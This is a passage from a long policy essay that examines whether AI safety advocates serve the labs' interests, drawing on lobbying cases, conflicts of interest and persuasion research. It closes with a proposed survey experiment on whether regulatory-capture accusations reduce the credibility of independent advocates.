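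Regulatory capture is still possible in Anthropic's case, because it is the only one of these companies that has repeatedly worked for binding rules. But the rules it helped to pass exempt small competitors, which counts heavily against the usual form of the motive claim. Its conduct fits sincere concern combined with a strong wish to choose the rules that bind it, and the October draft shows how much that wish can weaken a safety law. If the revised bill restores qualified evaluators and a workable power to block releases, and exempts companies with little revenue, Anthropic will be asking for rules that burden it more than they burden a start-up.

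## Case reports: how suspicion of the labs spread to independent advocates

The lobbying record covers companies, so it can't establish whether people outside the labs were acting on the labs' behalf. Establishing that would require evidence of a tie that let a lab influence what an advocate says or how widely she is heard, and some sign that the lab had used it. Journalists and critics have documented many ties since 2023, some of them close. Their reports are good evidence of who accused whom, but they seldom show that an accusation changed a vote or anyone's mind.

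### One sentence, signed by lab chiefs and academics

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers. Critics could now point to academics and lab chiefs on the same list. Five months later, LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of helping the labs.

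Signing the same statement connects people only weakly. The signatories didn't ask for a licence, a threshold or any other rule, so an academic who signed wasn't endorsing anything the labs wanted from Congress. Representative Ted Lieu also signed, but the statement doesn't seem to have been what convinced him. At a Brookings webinar that September, the moderator recalled that Lieu had published an article in January headed "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. AI Freaks Me Out." Lieu said at the webinar that he wanted a public commission on AI because voters had no idea what experts or "Silicon Valley titans" told him in private.

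The lab chiefs' signatures help campaigners but also raise suspicion. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meeting British parliamentarians on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. She showed them the list of signatories because she lacked the standing to make claims about extinction herself. Some replied that the chief executives were hyping AI to attract investment. She called this a fair concern and pointed to Hinton and Bengio, and to lab employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

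The parliamentarians, like Whittaker, were complaining about hype, not rules that keep competitors out. García Martínez's answer works against both charges as far as sincerity goes, since Hinton and Bengio had no lab to finance or protect. But she still opened her pitch with the executives' names, so she was relying on the authority of people whose motives her listeners doubted.

### Fellows in Congress and their funder

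In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the most detailed early report on ties between advocates and labs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. One fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime.

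Open Philanthropy's own links to the labs were extensive:

- It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer for AI policy at the foundation, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.

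Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts paid by the foundation would push for licensing rules that only a few companies could meet. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Licensing would protect a lab only if Congress acted, while distraction would help it most if Congress did nothing about the products the lab already sells.

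Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so favour smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks but also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

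Most of the money Politico traced went from the foundation to a lab or to advocates. None of it went from a lab to an advocate, the direction the association claim would most naturally suggest. Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are the exception, because they gave the advocates' main funder a stake in a lab's success. His promise means he won't get richer from them, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. The friendships and the marriage could also have influenced people without any payment, but they are equally what one would expect if a small group had worried about AI for years before some of them started companies and others gave out grants.

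Comparing what the advocates and the labs wanted is a better way to look for influence. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to several people in another policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, and in September its chief executive joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Yet Alstott was lobbying for a policy that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the supposedly favoured company, publicly opposed that June because it "looks like picking winners". The comparison helps Alstott less in OpenAI's case, since Altman did want licences.

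RAND said that no funder could influence its conclusions and that Alstott had asked for discretion because the draft wasn't final. Even so, people who might have objected to the proposal had no chance to read it. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its Horizon fellow was working on the senator's licensing plan, which Congress never passed.

The accusation got stronger as others repeated it. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although much of Politico's information about the fellows came from Horizon's own website. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later brought up Horizon's first grant again. By then the dispute had grown to include chip export controls.

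By November 2025 the target had changed, and Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by rich donors, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion to a few people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype.

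These donors are not labs, so even a complete record of their grants would not prove the association claim. Sacks's evidence that the donations had swayed Americans was a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans, but two countries can differ on that for many reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which do not seem to be the fears the donors would have wanted to spread.

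### What congressional staff asked

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, gives the best account from the other side of these meetings. Akash, who was working on policy at CAIS, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, mostly arranged by cold-emailing their offices. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. They also asked about deepfakes and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Several wanted to see draft legislation for the licensing regime he was describing.

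None of the questions Akash lists is about whether licences would protect OpenAI or whether CAIS was working for the labs. The question about innovation comes closest, since a staffer who asks it may be thinking of start-ups. The timing matters, because Altman had only just testified and most of the well-known critics hadn't yet published. Akash also warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and wouldn't tell him he had wasted their time, so one who suspected him of fronting for a lab might have kept quiet.

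His account fits badly with the idea of a well-coordinated network. Before he went, he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, and most had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One prominent figure told him not to go. He concluded that outsiders overestimate how much secret manoeuvring there is in Washington, although Alstott's confidential proposal had reached dozens of staffers only weeks earlier. The meetings led staffers to send him drafts and introduce him to colleagues, but he thought only about four of the staffers both cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill.

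Suspicion of AI companies was easy to find in Congress by 2026. At a roundtable that April, lawmakers asked the experts whether AI firms were good actors, SecurityWeek reported. Distrust of the companies is different from distrust of the advocates who want to regulate them, and it could help those advocates.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

On 19 July 2024, while California's legislators were considering SB 1047, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched that week and sold tools for checking the safety of AI models. CAIS's lobbying arm had helped draft the bill and was one of its sponsors. The bill required outside audits, and Pirate Wires suggested that Hendrycks could profit if it became law.

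Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047, wasn't an auditing firm and wouldn't design products to meet the bill's requirements. Hendrycks also took no shares in Musk's company xAI, which paid him $1 a year as a safety adviser, according to Time.

Hendrycks's conflict of interest needed fixing, but it didn't favour the labs, because an auditor earns more when labs have to buy more audits. In Yandle's terms, he risked becoming a bootlegger on his own account rather than an unwitting Baptist for OpenAI. Giving up his shares in Gray Swan removed his financial reason to want compulsory audits, though not his friendships there or any hope that the company would do well.

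The accusation doesn't appear to have decided the outcome of SB 1047. Both houses passed the bill the month after Hendrycks divested. Governor Newsom then vetoed it, for stated reasons unrelated to Hendrycks. Fortune (2024) describes a much more prominent dispute over whether the bill would stifle innovation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A year later, OpenAI made the accusation itself, suspecting that Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was behind its critics. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the company served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business.

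OpenAI asked for much more than evidence of that. According to the documents in *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi, a fierce critic of OpenAI's conduct, the company demanded the names of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates. It also wanted all documents and communications about SB 53, which Encode was promoting and OpenAI had declined to endorse. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small watchdog, received a similar demand. He said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

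Calvin answered that Musk didn't fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI whether Musk paid him, adding "man I wish". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said lawyers usually start with broad wording and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that the groups kept dodging the question of who was "really funding them", according to The Decoder.

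OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying for a brief that helped him in court, but that doesn't explain why it needed every message about a state safety bill. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that Musk paid either group. Calvin refused to hand over his private messages, and Kwon later said the evidence-gathering period had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered.

The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, but they took up the time of an organisation with three full-time staff. Calvin kept quiet about the details until the bill was safe because he didn't want to distract from it. His case also counts against the usual association claim, since a lab has little reason to send a sheriff's deputy to the home of someone who is serving its interests. But OpenAI suspected that Encode served a competitor, and any advocate who opposes one lab can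 face that charge.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. In September 2026, Amodei named it as an example of the outside evaluators that Anthropic would give employee-like access. METR's critics worry less about its campaigning than about whether it can judge a company while working inside it.

Karpf bases his objection on pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much as the staff they watch, he thinks the money will have to come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few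 people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

METR had for years declined payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. That policy addresses who pays the evaluators now but not who might hire them later. A two-year ban on working for an evaluated company after leaving METR would address the second problem but make it harder to recruit people.

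The pay gap and the desk inside Anthropic are reasons to expect pressure on METR, but they aren't evidence that it has softened a finding. A critical report that led Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be strong evidence of METR's independence.

### Groups that want to stop the labs

Some advocates ask for things that no frontier lab wants. PauseAI, a protest group that started in the Netherlands in 2023, calls for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models, and its members have demonstrated outside the offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, before any of these labs existed, wants an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence. ControlAI also wants a global ban, and says on its web page about its American work that it has briefed more than 100 members of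 Congress and staff since mid-2025.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 CAIS sentence about the danger of AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the new statement too, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis didn't sign this call for a prohibition, which would have shut down their labs' main project.

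The association claim fits these groups poorly because they campaign for a prohibition rather than a licence. A licence would let a leading company go on building and selling better models while others struggled to qualify, whereas a prohibition would take away the products that justify its share price. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepared to list its shares, was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Groups campaigning to abolish much of that market are unlikely to be fronts for the company.

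A ban could still hurt small developers. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the treaty would stop every frontier lab and many open-weight developers from training their next models. If existing models could stay on sale, their owners would also be protected from new competitors, much as Marlboro was under the tobacco law. So the effect claim has some merit even here. But the labs would give up most of their expected growth for that protection, and none has asked for such a deal.

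These groups also have ties to the labs. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has donated to MIRI, and led the 2021 investment in Anthropic that Moskovitz took part in. MIRI's early conferences helped DeepMind's founders meet their first big investor. Critics can fairly say that people who feared AI helped create the labs. A funding tie is a reason to check what a group asks for, but the organisations Tallinn supports still demand a ban that could make his shares worth far less, which counts in their favour.

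### What advocates have done about the suspicion

Critics most often ask for disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure" of where the fellows came from. A published list of donors and amounts lets anyone check for lab money, and OpenAI could have used one to answer its question to Encode more easily than with a subpoena. But the list can't show whether the money changed anything, and it gives hostile readers more names to add to a map of connections. Some donors to small groups may also have good reasons to stay private when a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is asking about them.

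Refusing lab money goes further, because it removes a direct incentive. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That rules out one selfish reason for his warning, though he could still be mistaken or want attention. Public First Action, by contrast, accepted $20 million from Anthropic. It may have already agreed with the company, but unlike Coxon, it can't answer suspicion by pointing to money it gave up.

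An organisation that takes no money from a lab may still depend on a donor who cares what the labs think. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's US branch, argues that many effective altruist funders avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they don't want to lose influence inside the companies. If she is right, the labs affect which advocates get heard without paying anyone, and donor lists would not show it because they leave out grants that were never made. This would be better evidence for the association claim than most of the grants on Weiss-Blatt's map, but it would also mean that the claim applied mainly to moderate groups.

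Advocates have also written exemptions for small developers into the bills they sponsor, as in SB 1047 and SB 53. Exemptions are the right response to the effect claim, because they change who bears the cost. They can't repair distrust of the sponsors, and Andreessen Horowitz kept saying that such laws would entrench big companies. They also do little for a start-up that relies on open weights from a company large enough to be covered.

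Advocates show their independence most persuasively by backing rules that labs oppose. According to the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, Encode helped pass safety laws in California and New York and fought federal pre-emption of state laws. OpenAI had wanted pre-emption, but Anthropic opposed the freeze on state laws and endorsed California's SB 53, so a suspicious reader could decide that Encode was on Anthropic's side. Advocates can avoid this suspicion only by making demands that every lab rejects, and those are usually the hardest to get passed.

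ControlAI's British campaign suggests how an advocate might work around that difficulty. When the campaign began in 2024, it asked parliamentarians to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and staffers warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's second account, reports that more than 100 had signed by February 2026 and that some were calling for a prohibition in debates. These are among the few documented cases of lawmakers taking a new public position after meeting independent advocates. The count comes from the campaign itself, and signing is a much smaller commitment for a parliamentarian than voting for a binding law.

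## Surveys and experiments: does a speaker's interest make a warning less believed?

Psychologists have found only partial support for the idea that a warning becomes less persuasive once people suspect that the speaker has something to gain. Critics and campaigners both tend to assume this is true, and psychologists have tested it since the 1960s, mostly on topics far removed from AI.

### How far a warning should move a listener

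If a lab would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, then by Bayes' rule its warning should not change a listener's estimate of the danger, but warnings from other speakers can raise that estimate a great deal. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the listener puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent before anyone speaks.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
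|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that sounds the alarm whatever the truth | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Lab that profits from alarm but has some scruples | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Engineer who gives up her shares to speak | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The engineer has so much to lose by speaking that she would usually keep quiet even about a real danger. But she would almost never raise a false alarm, so her warning changes the listener's belief the most. The second lab is probably more realistic than the first, since even a company that wants a licensing barrier has something to lose from frightened customers.

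Suppose that, after the second lab has spoken, a university professor gives the same warning. Judging for herself, she would warn 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A listener who thinks she made up her own mind raises his estimate that the danger is real from 14 per cent to 50. One who thinks she repeats whatever the lab says stays at 14, because he has learned nothing new.

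Many listeners will be unsure. If the listener sees a chance d that she is repeating the lab, then, once the lab has warned:

chance that she warns = d + (1 − d) × chance that she would warn on her own

With d at 10 per cent, she warns 64 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 19 per cent if it isn't, and her warning raises the listener's estimate only to 36 per cent. With d at 50 per cent, the estimate reaches about 20 per cent. A slight suspicion lowers the estimate so much because a mouthpiece repeats every false alarm, and a careful professor rarely raises one.

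The association claim can therefore greatly reduce an advocate's credibility even if no one proves it. She can lower d by doing something a mouthpiece wouldn't, such as asking for a rule that the lab opposes. Two warnings can also depend on each other when the speakers have no financial or personal ties. If the professor and the lab both rely on the same experiment, her warning adds less than it seems to. Evidence that the listener can check himself avoids both problems.

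### A criminal who wants tougher courts

In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams compared speakers who argued for and against their own interests. A criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to the summary in Rozenberg Quarterly. He had nothing to gain from it, so his audience couldn't dismiss his argument as selfish.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked more closely at the reasons. Participants read about a small western town whose main company could either change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech that favoured the river. The researchers varied his past ties (to industry or to environmentalists) and his audience (company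 workers, or environmentalists and tourism businesses).

The lawyer was less persuasive when his background or his audience could explain what he said. Participants thought he was insincere if he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear. If he only had an environmentalist background, they thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the matter clearly.

This weakens a common defence of people who warn about AI. Hinton's resignation from Google and Amodei's remarks from 2013 are good evidence that they mean what they say, but a listener can accept that and still think that years among worried colleagues have given them a one-sided view. Laura Wallace, a psychologist at Ohio State University, found a similar pattern with news sources. Courthouse News reports that people may consider a source honest and still find it less credible because they think it is biased.

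Researchers differ on how reliable these effects are. Petty, Fleming and colleagues write that research has "consistently found" that speakers seem more trustworthy when they defy expectations. Wood was more cautious, noting that some studies hadn't produced the predicted effects. In one of those studies, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Speakers may therefore gain more by arguing against their own interest than they lose by arguing for it.

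The participants in the river study also started out neutral, whereas many people already take a side on AI. Wood expected listeners who strongly disagreed with a speaker to call him biased even if he argued against his own side.

A lab chief who says that his own product could kill people seems at first to be speaking against his own interest, like the criminal who wants tougher courts. According to the capture argument, he has a selfish motive, because he wants regulation that would hurt his competitors. A listener who accepts this will no longer give him extra credit for candour. But if Koeske and Crano's result holds for AI, he may lose only that extra credit and still be as persuasive as an ordinary speaker.

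### Listeners who know about the conflict

People also make poor use of what they know about a speaker's interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off.

Cain gives the details in a dissertation of the same title. In the first experiment, 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw six jars of coins, each for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses of the coins' value. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators written suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate, and the estimators knew this. The other advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and in half of the groups with these advisers, each suggestion came with a note disclosing this incentive.

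| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. Cain suggests that they expected the estimators to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, or felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned. The estimators did move further from the suggestions, by $7.64 on average instead of $5.17, but that difference could be due to chance and was too small to cancel the extra exaggeration.

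The jars were a flawed test. They held $18.16 on average and the students tended to guess low, so inflated advice often brought them closer to the truth by accident, and ignoring it took them further away. Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. This time disclosure clearly made the estimators more sceptical, which tended to improve their estimates, but they still didn't discount the advice enough.

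Telling people that someone is manipulating them may not reduce that person's influence either. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from a person who wanted their answers to be artificially high or low, and others that it was random. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. But only about 14 students saw each combination of figure and warning, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

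If people react to AI in the same way, a chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe may stay in their minds even after a critic has called it self-serving. He might also feel freer to exaggerate because he knows that everyone is aware of his interest. Unlike the students, who dealt with a single anonymous adviser, legislators hear from competing lobbyists for years and can learn whom to trust.

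People may not suspect everyone with a conflict of interest equally. Cain cites research in which people readily accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected. Similarly, a senator who distrusts AI companies might still trust the AI adviser in his own office.

### What the polls measure

By autumn 2026 the capture argument had circulated for more than three years, yet most Americans were worried about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of those polled were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for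 AI companies.

In an AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development, 64 per cent of respondents answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A complete halt has less support, since *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

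In a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. If the capture argument has made people suspicious of regulation, it hasn't persuaded most of them to oppose it.

These answers are weaker evidence that people trust the companies. In an Economist poll reported by YouGov (2026), 58 per cent said they trusted AI not much or not at all. Distrust of a product makes a warning about it easier to believe, even when it comes from the manufacturer. Strong support for independent standards suggests that many people accept the danger and doubt that the companies will deal with it on their own.

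People may also have become worried for reasons largely unrelated to what lab chiefs say. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less favorable that year, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement, and that fewer people thought AI did various tasks better than humans.

To measure how much credibility anyone has lost because of the accusation, pollsters would have to ask people how far they would believe a lab chief, a university scientist and a non-profit about the dangers of AI, and whether they think AI companies exaggerate those dangers. They would also need answers from before the accusation spread, or from people who hadn't heard it. Questions about fear, pace and regulation can't show how much credibility was lost.

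### Warnings without a named speaker

Whittaker, Raji and others argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the present harms of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five on a single topic: existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not tone.

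In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely throughout. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint that the headlines drew attention away from those harms. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't appear again in the larger third experiment.

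The distraction charge is therefore weak as a claim about what the public worries about. It could still be true of Congress, since a committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend that month on biased hiring software, even if its members care about both.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that a warning can raise concern. They didn't vary who gave the warning or what that person stood to gain, and they didn't measure trust in the speaker, so they don't show whether the warning would have raised less concern if participants had known that it came from a company seeking a licence.

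Warnings can also fail for reasons unrelated to the speaker. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They say concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner might therefore blame the capture argument for a poor response when the subject of the message caused it.

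### What regulators get to read

Officials who write detailed rules also receive evidence in writing. When an advocate cites a source that an official can look up, she has a reason to believe the advocate that doesn't depend on the advocate's motives. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied who supplies such sources. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies, leaving out mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked up by hand.

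For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Trade associations emphasized laws and government documents. A company that cites little in its own comment may therefore benefit from the sources its trade association cites.

More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Businesses had produced 16 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40 per cent for universities. These figures don't support the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not yet passed peer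 review and made up 64 per cent of their citations to their own research.

These findings count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence others can't match, at least in public comments. But the business category includes far more than the frontier labs, and companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the choices open to an official, because the groups draw on many kinds of source. The label is generous, since a campaigner can easily find a court ruling, a government report and a journal article that all support the same position, and Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies each comment supported.

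They also couldn't measure whether the citations influenced anyone. The earlier research they review is mixed. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the time when an agency cited a comment, it hadn't changed the binding text in response.

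### An experiment on the capture argument itself

Former environmental regulators may judge advocates differently from the people who vote on AI laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* covers a more relevant group, but its surveys date from 2022 and 2023, before most of the dispute. None of the experiments above showed people the capture argument and then measured their trust in an independent advocate.

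An experiment could do this by giving most participants the same warning about AI, with the same request for safety tests, and varying two things at random:

- the speaker, who would be a lab's chief executive, a professor with no lab money or the director of a non-profit
- an article to read beforehand, which would either accuse the labs of using fear to win rules against their competitors or discuss something unrelated

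A control group would read one of the two articles but no warning. All participants would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say whether they supported the tests. Those who had read a warning would also rate the speaker's honesty and bias separately, since people can doubt one without doubting the other.

The most important result would be the article's effect on the professor's credibility. The article accuses only the labs, so if it made readers believe her warning less, suspicion would have spread to someone the article didn't mention. A further version could have her ask for a ban that every lab opposes. If that restored her credibility, advocates would know that such demands make people trust them more, as well as making their bills harder to pass.

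The control group would show whether people discount the warning too much. Among people who had read the accusation, those who ignored the warning completely should give about the same estimate of the risk as those who never saw it. If people who had seen the warning gave lower estimates, they would be treating a suspect warning as evidence of safety.

Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. Testing whether the accusation hurts the executive more than the professor requires comparing two differences, which takes about 780 people per group. With three speakers and a control, each with two articles, the experiment would have eight groups and need about 6,300 people, well below the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

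Legislators would be much harder to recruit. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, and if a tenth of them took part, researchers could fill only two groups of 370. They would probably have to drop the executive and the non-profit director and test only whether the accusation damages the professor's credibility. Congressional staff are used to being polite to people who want something from them, so their ratings might be too generous. The researchers could offer each participant an hour's briefing with the professor and count how many accept, because giving up an hour is harder for a busy staffer than giving a good rating.
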